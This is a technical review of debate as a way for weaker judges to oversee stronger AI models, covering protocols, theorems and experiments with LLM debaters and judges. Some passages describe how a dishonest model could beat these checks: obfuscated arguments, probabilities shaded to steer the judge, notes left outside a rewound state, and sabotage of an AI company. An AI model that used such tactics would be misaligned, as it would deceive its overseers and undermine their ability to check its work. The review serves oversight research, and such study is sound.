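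The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it on images of handwritten digits that two debating programs could see and the judge, an image classifier, could not. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels from the digit, the judge identified it 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. It won on only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, which supports making debaters commit to an answer. Neither program could fake a pixel, but a debater arguing in words can misstate what a file contains, so the judge of such a debate needs access to the agent's files as well as the debaters' descriptions of them.

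*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) argues that truth may not always have this advantage. An argument with many parts may be harder to defend whether or not it is true, and a debater that can choose its answer will choose the one that is easiest to defend. The rule that one refuted point loses the debate suits a study that needs all twenty of its claims, but not a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, where losing one piece changes little. For those cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

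Showing that the game rewards honesty is only part of an argument for trusting the trained model. Buhl and Pfau (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a research agent that could sabotage the AI company it works for. Their argument that it won't rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest once deployed, and its deployment setting can tolerate some errors. The conditions on the judge and the debaters matter mainly for the second claim.

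### One honest party is enough

The idea that a weak judge needs only one honest party came up earlier in work on cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client who rents computing power from servers it doesn't trust. Running the same program on several servers and taking a majority vote works only if most of them are honest. The protocols in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) guarantee that the client finds the right answer if at least one server is honest.

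Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* how this works. If two servers start from the same state and finish with different outputs, there must be a first step at which they diverge. The referee, who may be the client, asks each server for a short fingerprint of its state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverge later, and if not, they diverge earlier. Repeating this locates the step in about 20 questions for a program of a million steps. The referee then reruns only that step to see which server got it wrong. Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural network training, where the referee reruns a single operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

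The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest. If they all give different wrong answers, the referee still eliminates all but one answer and accepts it. If they all give the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. A judge would likewise have no dispute to settle between two copies of one model that share a mistaken belief.

Refereed delegation also requires honest servers to produce results that match bit for bit. Ordinary hardware doesn't ensure this, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that fixes the order of operations. No similar measure would make two honest reviewers agree on whether a data choice is defensible.

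An honest server has another advantage over an honest debater. It has run the whole program, so it knows its own state at every step and can always answer the referee, but an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on games in which people debated physics problems in front of lay judges. Judges from an online work platform were often inattentive, so the researchers admitted only those who passed a reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

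Dishonest debaters did well at first by avoiding precise answers or using words ambiguously. In response, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to set out their claims in a fixed structure and let them question an opponent's teammate who hadn't seen the later part of the debate. If the teammate explained a term differently, the judge could see that its meaning had shifted.

Researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the flaw with reasonable effort. To build one, a debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and is about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that its answer follows, and repeats the process for each of these two steps.

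Barnes and Christiano give an example in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the implication is false because F is false. If A is false, the implication holds, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so a randomly chosen claim has a less than 0.1% chance of being false.

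An example from cryptography shows why a capable critic may be unable to do better than chance at finding a false claim. Suppose the proposer says that a large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. The critic can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal its factors. The proposer responds by dividing the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals and claiming, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but to identify it, the critic would have to learn roughly where the smaller factor lies, and no fast method is publicly known for factoring such numbers on ordinary computers. If the critic guesses, it has one chance in 1,000 of picking the right interval, and then it faces the same problem inside that interval. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*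 uses a similar division into intervals to show that a liar can produce such an argument with little computation, while the honest side may have to check every part.

The judge hears much the same debate whether a long, complicated argument is flawed and an honest critic can't find the mistake, or the argument is correct and the critic is lying about there being one. If the judge rules for the argument, false conclusions get through and the protocol isn't sound. If the judge rules against it, true conclusions fail whenever their proofs are long, and the protocol isn't complete.

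Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring trick would work in a real debate, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They couldn't find a comparable way for the honest side to expose the dishonest argument in the physics debates. Honest arguments in those debates were also long. Two that they drew up had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out, and the debaters' probabilities for a leaf differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. An expert who had worked through hundreds of similar problems might sense that an argument was suspicious, but couldn't easily pass that experience on to a lay judge.

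Obfuscation breaks the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The lie survives even if the judge is perfect at the leaves, the game is zero-sum and the debaters are identical, because neither debater knows where the flaw is. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would factor the number. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust debate only for problems in the class MA. These are roughly the problems that a judge can settle from one written proof with the help of random checks, so debate loses most of its theoretical advantage over reading a proof.

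In the department's case, the critic might have good evidence from other surveys that the study's conclusion is wrong, but not know which of the 180 leaves is false. If it chose at random at each level, it would have a 1 in 180 chance of reaching the false leaf. Its chances are much better if a false conclusion requires many false leaves. If at least 18 of the 180 had to be wrong, 22 random checks would find one at least 1 − 0.9²² = 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano accept large arguments that are robust in this way. Later protocols, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) and by Li and colleagues, require the proposer's argument not to depend on every step being exactly right.

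## Debate rules for debaters with limited computing power

Since 2023, theorists have proposed debate rules under which an honest debater can win without the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE theorem assumes.

The proofs treat human judgement as a black box that debaters and the judge can question but not inspect. Its answers are true by definition, so a protocol can guarantee at most the verdict that people would reach if they had time to check everything. A debater consults the black box by predicting what a person would say, but a real person has to answer the judge's questions, so the number of those questions determines how much human labour the protocol needs.

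### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the proposer writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. An honest critic can then find a mistake by going through the steps one at a time, and the judge needs to check only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater does little more work than the task itself takes, and the judge does far less. If the task takes T steps and S units of memory, and people always give the same answer to the same question, the debaters need time on the order of T log T. The judge needs time on the order of S log T, plus a fixed number of human judgements.

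People don't always give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes it roughly as follows.

1. At each step, the proposer states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the steps before it.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. They get one number from an independent copy of each debater, add the two and drop the whole part, so neither side can rig the draw alone.
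3. The step comes out "yes" if the random number is no higher than the stated probability.
4. The critic, acting as cross-examiner, can stop the game if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.
5. If the critic stops the game, the judge samples that one step many times, asking people afresh each time if the step is a human judgement. The critic wins if the share of "yes" results differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(4d). Otherwise the proposer wins.
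6. If the critic never stops the game, the last step gives the verdict.

The protocol works only if the task is K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting the probability of every human "yes" by at most ε shifts the probability of the final verdict by at most Kε. Otherwise, a dishonest proposer could change the outcome by misstating every probability by too little for the critic to notice. The margin of error depends on K, with d = 150K. A careful critic misses only misstatements smaller than 1/d, so together these move the final probability by less than K/d, or 1/150.

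The honest side is then more likely than not to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome makes the verdict more reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. The judge samples the disputed step

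192 d² ln 100

times. For K = 1, that is about 20 million. If the verdict is "yes" only when twenty judgements all come out "yes", each with a probability close to 1, then K is about 20 and the number rises to 8 billion. Constants in proofs like this are usually loose, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the cost grows with the square of K, which makes the protocol a poor fit for long chains of uncertain judgements.

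The proposer has to write out the full argument because the critic needs it to find a flaw. In the factoring example, the dishonest proposer never showed the divisions behind its claims about the 1,000 intervals. Under this rule it would have to write out every division, which is impossible for a large enough number, so it couldn't make the argument. An honest proposer faces the same requirement, so a true claim also fails if its full justification is too long to write. An agent that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

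### Giving each part a probability

Prover-estimator debate lets the proposer go back to splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the critic with an estimator, who only says how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The proposer says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
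2. The proposer says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The rules draw one combination at random from those probabilities and work out what it implies for the claim. The proposer gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
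5. The proposer picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum. The proposer also receives a small initial reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

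In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 99.9% probability of being true, but the conclusion that the number is prime has a probability of zero. The proposer can gain only by naming a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If the proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't expect to gain.

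This defence also lets the estimator use the same trick against a true argument, so the protocol needs a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. A conclusion that depends on twenty sub-claims all being true has ρ = 20, because if exactly one is false every time, each can be false only 5% of the time while the conclusion is always wrong.

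Suppose the study is sound, the department's agent offers those twenty claims, the official can judge each one directly, and ρ = 4. An honest estimator says the study is sound and loses the initial 1/4², or 0.0625, to the proposer. A dishonest estimator says that the study is certainly unsound and that exactly one of the claims is false, so each has a 95% probability of being true. The proposer picks any claim, the official confirms it, and the proposer gains 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the estimator loses less by lying than by telling the truth.

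Now suppose that one claim is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives the same probabilities. If the proposer picks a claim and says that 95% is too low, it gains 0.05 with probability 0.95 and loses 0.95 with probability 0.05, so its expected gain is zero. The false argument fails even though it isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, it rejects some true claims but still doesn't reward false ones. The proposer needs only one stable argument for each true claim, even if many unstable ones exist.

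Setting ρ = 20 would stop the estimator from profiting by its lie, since it would then lose only 1/400 by agreeing with the proposer. But the initial payment in a debate with d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator's errors have to be small compared with that. The amount of computation in the proof grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. With three levels, raising ρ from 4 to 20 divides the payment by 625 and multiplies the computation by about 390,000.

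The work also grows with q × 2^(3q), because the estimator has to cover every combination of answers. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty, so the proposer has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The protocol requires little human effort because a person judges only the last sub-claim.

The guarantee for true claims also requires that the proposer can answer every sub-claim it uses. If it can, and the arguments are stable, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces a proposer that answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly, where ε is an error level chosen in advance. If no suitable arguments exist, the proposer's average payoff falls below a known threshold, so the overseer can tell that training has failed.

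The current theorem dates from July 2026. An earlier preprint defined stability by how much conditional probabilities could change, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition limits changes in each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a simpler game, in which nobody has to estimate probabilities.

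1. The proposer splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If these answers don't imply its answer to the claim, it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate repeats on that sub-claim.
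4. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that the debate has reached. The proposer wins if its answer was right.

Suppose the agent's study relies on a statistical assumption, and the department would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it were correct and supported it. The proposer says that 66 papers meet this standard. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even a critic that doesn't know which ones can pick one of the 66 at random and find a false claim with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

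Suppose the claim about each paper also rests on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and so on, for three levels in total. The critic has to pick a false claim three times in a row, so the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. The chance that n runs all miss it is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 293 runs. The judge checks one leaf question per run, while an exhaustive search would check all 99³ = 970,299.

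If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would overturn the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to rule this out, so it instead points out that the argument is too sensitive and wins at once. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgements, because an argument that fails if any one of them is wrong deserves suspicion.

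| Papers said to support the claim | False claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Runs for 99% certainty at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 5.5 | about 750 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | about 270 |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 2.6 | 77 |

The table uses exact counts, so its figure for 66 papers is slightly below the 293 runs calculated by rounding the chance down to 1/4.

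The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims under this rule. In the example, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

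The critic then picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ divided by the total. If the proposer's conclusion is false, correcting all the proposer's wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The critic therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and reaches a false leaf after d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, where all the supporting papers are alike. For an arbitrary rule, the number of sets to consider can double with each extra sub-claim.

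The department's original study does badly under these rules because its conclusion depends on all twenty claims being true. Its sensitivity is 20 at the first level and 3 at each of the next two, so the critic still has only a 1 in 180 chance of reaching a single false leaf. To pass with ρ = 4, the agent would have to rebuild its case so that the conclusion holds despite a few errors. It could perhaps do this by showing the same result in several independent surveys, but some true conclusions have no such support.

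The department would also have to agree that the sub-claims settle the claim. The protocol assumes that people can easily check this, but it could be hard to judge whether a majority of published papers is good evidence for a statistical assumption.

Mistakes by the judge can also make an honest proposer lose. In the proof this never happens, so one loss in 293 runs is enough to reject a claim. But if the official independently misjudges 1% of leaf questions, an honest proposer gets through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹³). The department could instead look at the share of runs lost, which would be 1% for an honest proposer and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one if the errors were random. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence would take roughly 1,500 runs, and could take many more if the dishonest proposer learned to build its arguments around questions that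 the official gets wrong.

### What the newer guarantee adds

In Li and colleagues' game, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest proposer wins whatever the critic does, and a critic who follows the rules will, with high probability over enough runs, catch a dishonest proposer, whatever strategy the proposer uses.

Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For every dishonest proposer, some estimator can limit its winnings, but a different proposer may require a different estimator. The proposer keeps changing during training, so the estimator has to keep adapting. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when one honest strategy works against every opponent.

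The newer protocol's guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits errors only on average. If ε is 0.01, a proposer trained by prover-estimator debate is right on more than 95% of questions. That may be good enough for a training reward, but the errors could all fall on one kind of question, such as those where a wrong answer would do the most damage. The department has to decide about one study, so an average over other studies offers limited reassurance. The newer protocol catches any false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run, even if a dishonest proposer picked the claim because it was unusually hard to check.

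Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. If an argument has sensitivity at least ρ at each of its d levels and its leaf questions are all different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. In the 66-of-99 example, this lower bound is a little under 60 questions for 99% reliability, about a fifth of the number the protocol uses.

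In the proof, a checker asks m questions about a true argument. Changing the answers to some leaf questions can make the argument false in many ways. For at least one of these ways, the probability that the checker looks at any of the changed answers is at most m/ρᵈ. If it looks at none of them, it gets the same answers as before and gives the same verdict, which is now wrong.

This lower bound counts the critic's and the judge's questions together, so it limits how much work the two can save in total. It is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which can settle the same tree with a single human judgement, because the critic there may first have to go through all 970,299 leaves.

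One way past this limit might be to use the critic's own ability to solve the problem, which the sampling strategy ignores. Another would be to read the program that defines a correct answer instead of treating it as a black box. The strongest results about checking a single prover depend on this, but nobody can read the program behind human judgement. Li and colleagues leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough.

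### Winning honestly while steering the judge

All of these theorems concern the verdict, but a judge also learns other things from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked the judge to consider the cause. A critic that knows of two real flaws in the immigration study could likewise raise the one that makes a particular survey team look careless. The official would be right to reject the study, but might also stop trusting that team's other work.

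The paper proves a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. A proposer that wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact adds a small amount Δ to every probability it states if the fact is true, and subtracts Δ if it is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest critic almost never has grounds to stop the game, and the proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. But the information the judge could extract from the debate grows in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reveals a substantial part of the hidden fact.

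For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, so this would take about 2,400², or roughly 6 million, steps. Shorter debates would reveal less. The calculation assumes that most steps are uncertain, since a proposer can't shade the probability of a step whose result is obvious. It also measures what someone could work out from the transcript, which may be more than a human judge would notice.

The proposed remedy lets the critic challenge a pattern of small errors as well as a single large one. If the proposer's probabilities are biased in one direction over a window of W steps, the critic can stop the game and have the judge check the average error. This catches a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more. With a window of 25,600 steps, that is 1/(160d), a tenth of the bias that could previously go unnoticed. An honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with such a bias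 wins less than 1% of the time.

The judge has to do more work to check a longer window, though the debaters don't. The remedy also works only against a persistent bias in one direction. It wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing which true evidence to present, because none of its statements would be inaccurate. An overseer worried about this would have to check what judges believe after a debate, as well as whether their verdicts are right.

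### Whether the overseer needs a second, honest model

Like refereed delegation, debate depends on one side being honest, which is a questionable assumption if both debaters are copies of a model that the overseer doesn't trust.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that any debate with an efficient honest critic can be turned into a protocol with a single prover. The judge runs the honest critic's strategy itself. The proposer receives the same messages as before, so the guarantees carry over. The judge now uses as much computing time, and asks the black box as many questions, as the judge and critic did together in the debate.

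Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much work the critic does. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic may have to check every step of the argument. A judge that took over this job would again have to check everything, and a person would have to answer each question that the critic had answered by prediction. The second model is still valuable there because it lets the judge check the argument with little work. Chiesa and colleagues point to an earlier theorem that rules out checking a single prover with little work for arbitrary tasks that depend on a black box.

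The critic in the protocol of Li and colleagues only calculates weights and picks sub-claims at random. It doesn't need to identify which sub-claims are false, and it doesn't query the black box. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, the department could replace the critic with a short script. The protocol therefore doesn't need a second model when the argument is stable enough and the weights are easy to find. This replacement doesn't work directly for prover-estimator debate, because no single estimator is guaranteed to succeed against every proposer.

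*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a second model by using the overseer's control over the machine that runs the first. The overseer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

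1. The model carries out the task and prepares a long coded record of it, including every human judgement that the task relied on. It doesn't send the record.
2. The overseer saves the model's state.
3. The overseer asks for a few entries in the record, restoring the saved state before each request. The model has to answer as if it had fixed the whole record in advance.
4. The overseer uses these entries to check that the record is consistent. The coding spreads each part of the record over many entries, so a few are enough to expose an inconsistency with high probability.
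5. The overseer picks some of the recorded human judgements at random and puts the same questions to real people.

The task must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements change. A consistent record of a false result must then contain more than that fraction of wrong judgements, so a random sample of a few times 1/ε judgements will probably include a wrong one. Li and colleagues use a similar stability condition, but theirs lets the critic concentrate on the sub-claims that matter most. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, finding a false claim with 99% probability takes 25 random checks among all 99 papers, but only 16 among the 66 that supposedly support the claim.

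Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten digits from the original debate experiment. A program showed an image classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image, asked whether each set came from a particular digit, and returned the majority answer. The overseer checked this answer by asking the classifier about 76 questions, whether the program had used 256 sets of pixels or 67 million, and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong answer. With 67 million sets, checking took 12% as long as running the program directly, while the model being checked took about 60 times as long.

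This test shows that the protocol runs, but provides little evidence about how well it would oversee language models. The researchers chose images for which the majority was fairly clear. They also acknowledge that an overseer could estimate a simple majority just as well by sampling the classifier directly, without a prover. The protocol would be more useful for tasks that process judgements further or use earlier judgements to decide what to ask next.

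The method is also hard to apply to agents. The overseer needs an exact description of the task as a fixed computation, but a research agent decides what to do as it goes along. The guarantee also fails if the model can store anything the overseer doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a file outside the saved state could leave itself a note about the questions it has already answered. To prevent this, the overseer would have to restore every file and service the agent can change. The estimates of the work required also leave out saving and restoring the model.

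Arguments that depend on every step being right still need some other source of trust. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that whoever supplies a judgement sign it digitally. The model can then prove that it holds a complete set of signed judgements leading to its conclusion. This proof requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust task. The department could check it quickly, and the signatures would stop the agent from inventing a reviewer's answer. But a person would have to make and sign every judgement in the argument, so the method saves the official's time without reducing the total human work.

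## Whether debate helps a model judge weaker than the debaters

The proofs can't show whether a weak language model that reads an ordinary debate will judge it correctly. To find out, researchers have mostly prompted existing models to debate without training them for it, then asked another model to pick the right answer. These debates rarely narrow to a single claim, and the judge reads the whole transcript before deciding. They therefore test Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but not the full protocol.

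### Stories the judge hasn't read

The early tests used people as debaters and judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with short quotations from the story. Judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it all. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

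The opposing arguments contained no rebuttals, so the researchers wondered whether debate needed them. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had five minutes and also saw counter-arguments. When they had little incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with the arguments and counter-arguments as well. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

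Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judge completely, a design Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Judges did worse with a single human consultant, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

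*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got the design to work with models. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a program marked every quotation that appeared in the story. A model judge was right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between a model judge without help and one with the text.

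The same experiments offer some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' premise. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. As debaters got better at winning, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew and the judge became more accurate. In consultancy, extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

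The advantage may depend on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. When human judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the honest debater had picked poor quotations.

### Questions the judge can see in full

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

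When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

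GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges here because they were weaker than the debaters but could probably follow the arguments. Debate helped them little or not at all. Adding rounds didn't help, and neither did picking the most persuasive of four arguments. Debaters arguing for the right answer still had an advantage, but on these questions it didn't clearly grow with their skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports similarly mixed results.

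The contrast suggests that much of the earlier gain came from finding evidence. The department's official already has every file, so a debate would have to help by showing which ones to doubt.

### Consultants forced to argue for falsehoods

The usual consultancy baseline also makes debate look good because researchers assign the consultant's side, so half of the answers it defends are wrong. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones after hearing a consultant, but 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones after a debate. With assigned sides, the judge is correct 55% of the time with consultancy and 80% with debate. If the agent chooses its own side and is right 80% of the time, those figures become 76% and 80%.

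| Protocol | Accuracy, sides assigned | Accuracy, agent chooses | Wrong answers accepted per 100, agent chooses | Right answers rejected per 100, agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 55% | 76% | 16 | 8 |
| Debate | 80% | 80% | 4 | 16 |

The judge behaves the same way in both accuracy columns, but debate's lead shrinks from 25 percentage points to four. A judge that hears both sides will almost always be more accurate than one that, half of the time, hears only the wrong side.

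Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted their transcripts by which answer the model would have chosen on its own. When nothing was hidden from the judges, they were about equally accurate after open debate and open consultancy. But after debate they were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, and somewhat worse at recognising when it had chosen correctly. When the article was hidden from them, they were more accurate overall after open consultancy. An overseer who cares mainly about not rewarding wrong answers might still prefer debate.

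### What an agent gains by telling the truth

When the agent chooses its side, high accuracy may only mean that today's models usually choose the truth, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed comparing what an agent earns by arguing for each side. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that one. The agent score difference is

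ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

In the invented example, the score is log(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 for consultancy and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for debate. Accuracy with a free choice of side was almost the same for the two protocols, but an agent trained under consultancy would have very little reason to be truthful. The score is zero for the mock protocol in which the judge believes everything, because both probabilities are 1.

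When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on, so p_F = 1 − p_T and the metric gives the same information as the judge's accuracy. This equivalence fails in consultancy, so accuracy is a poor way to compare consultancy with debate. The metric also allows a fair comparison with a judge who hears no arguments. An agent facing that judge gets the most reward by giving the answer the judge already believes.

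Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of the metric based on squared errors, with a maximum score of 2, on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument without replying scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

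This is weak evidence that debate beats giving the judge no help, since the lead is small and comes from one judge model on easy problems. The score is also an average, so a protocol could favour honesty on most questions but reward lying on a few, which a model in training might learn to recognise. The researchers suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

### Five pairs of debater and judge

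In 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran a test with fewer confounds. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, and the debaters did not have to defend assigned sides.

1. The proposer solves the problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it is correct.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches, without seeing each other's speech from the same round.
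4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems whose solutions had to pass hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it exactly to a new grid.

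| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
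| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped on the first three pairs and made no measurable difference on the other two, where the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as more reliable. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on this pair, because using two independent consultants wasn't significantly better than using one.

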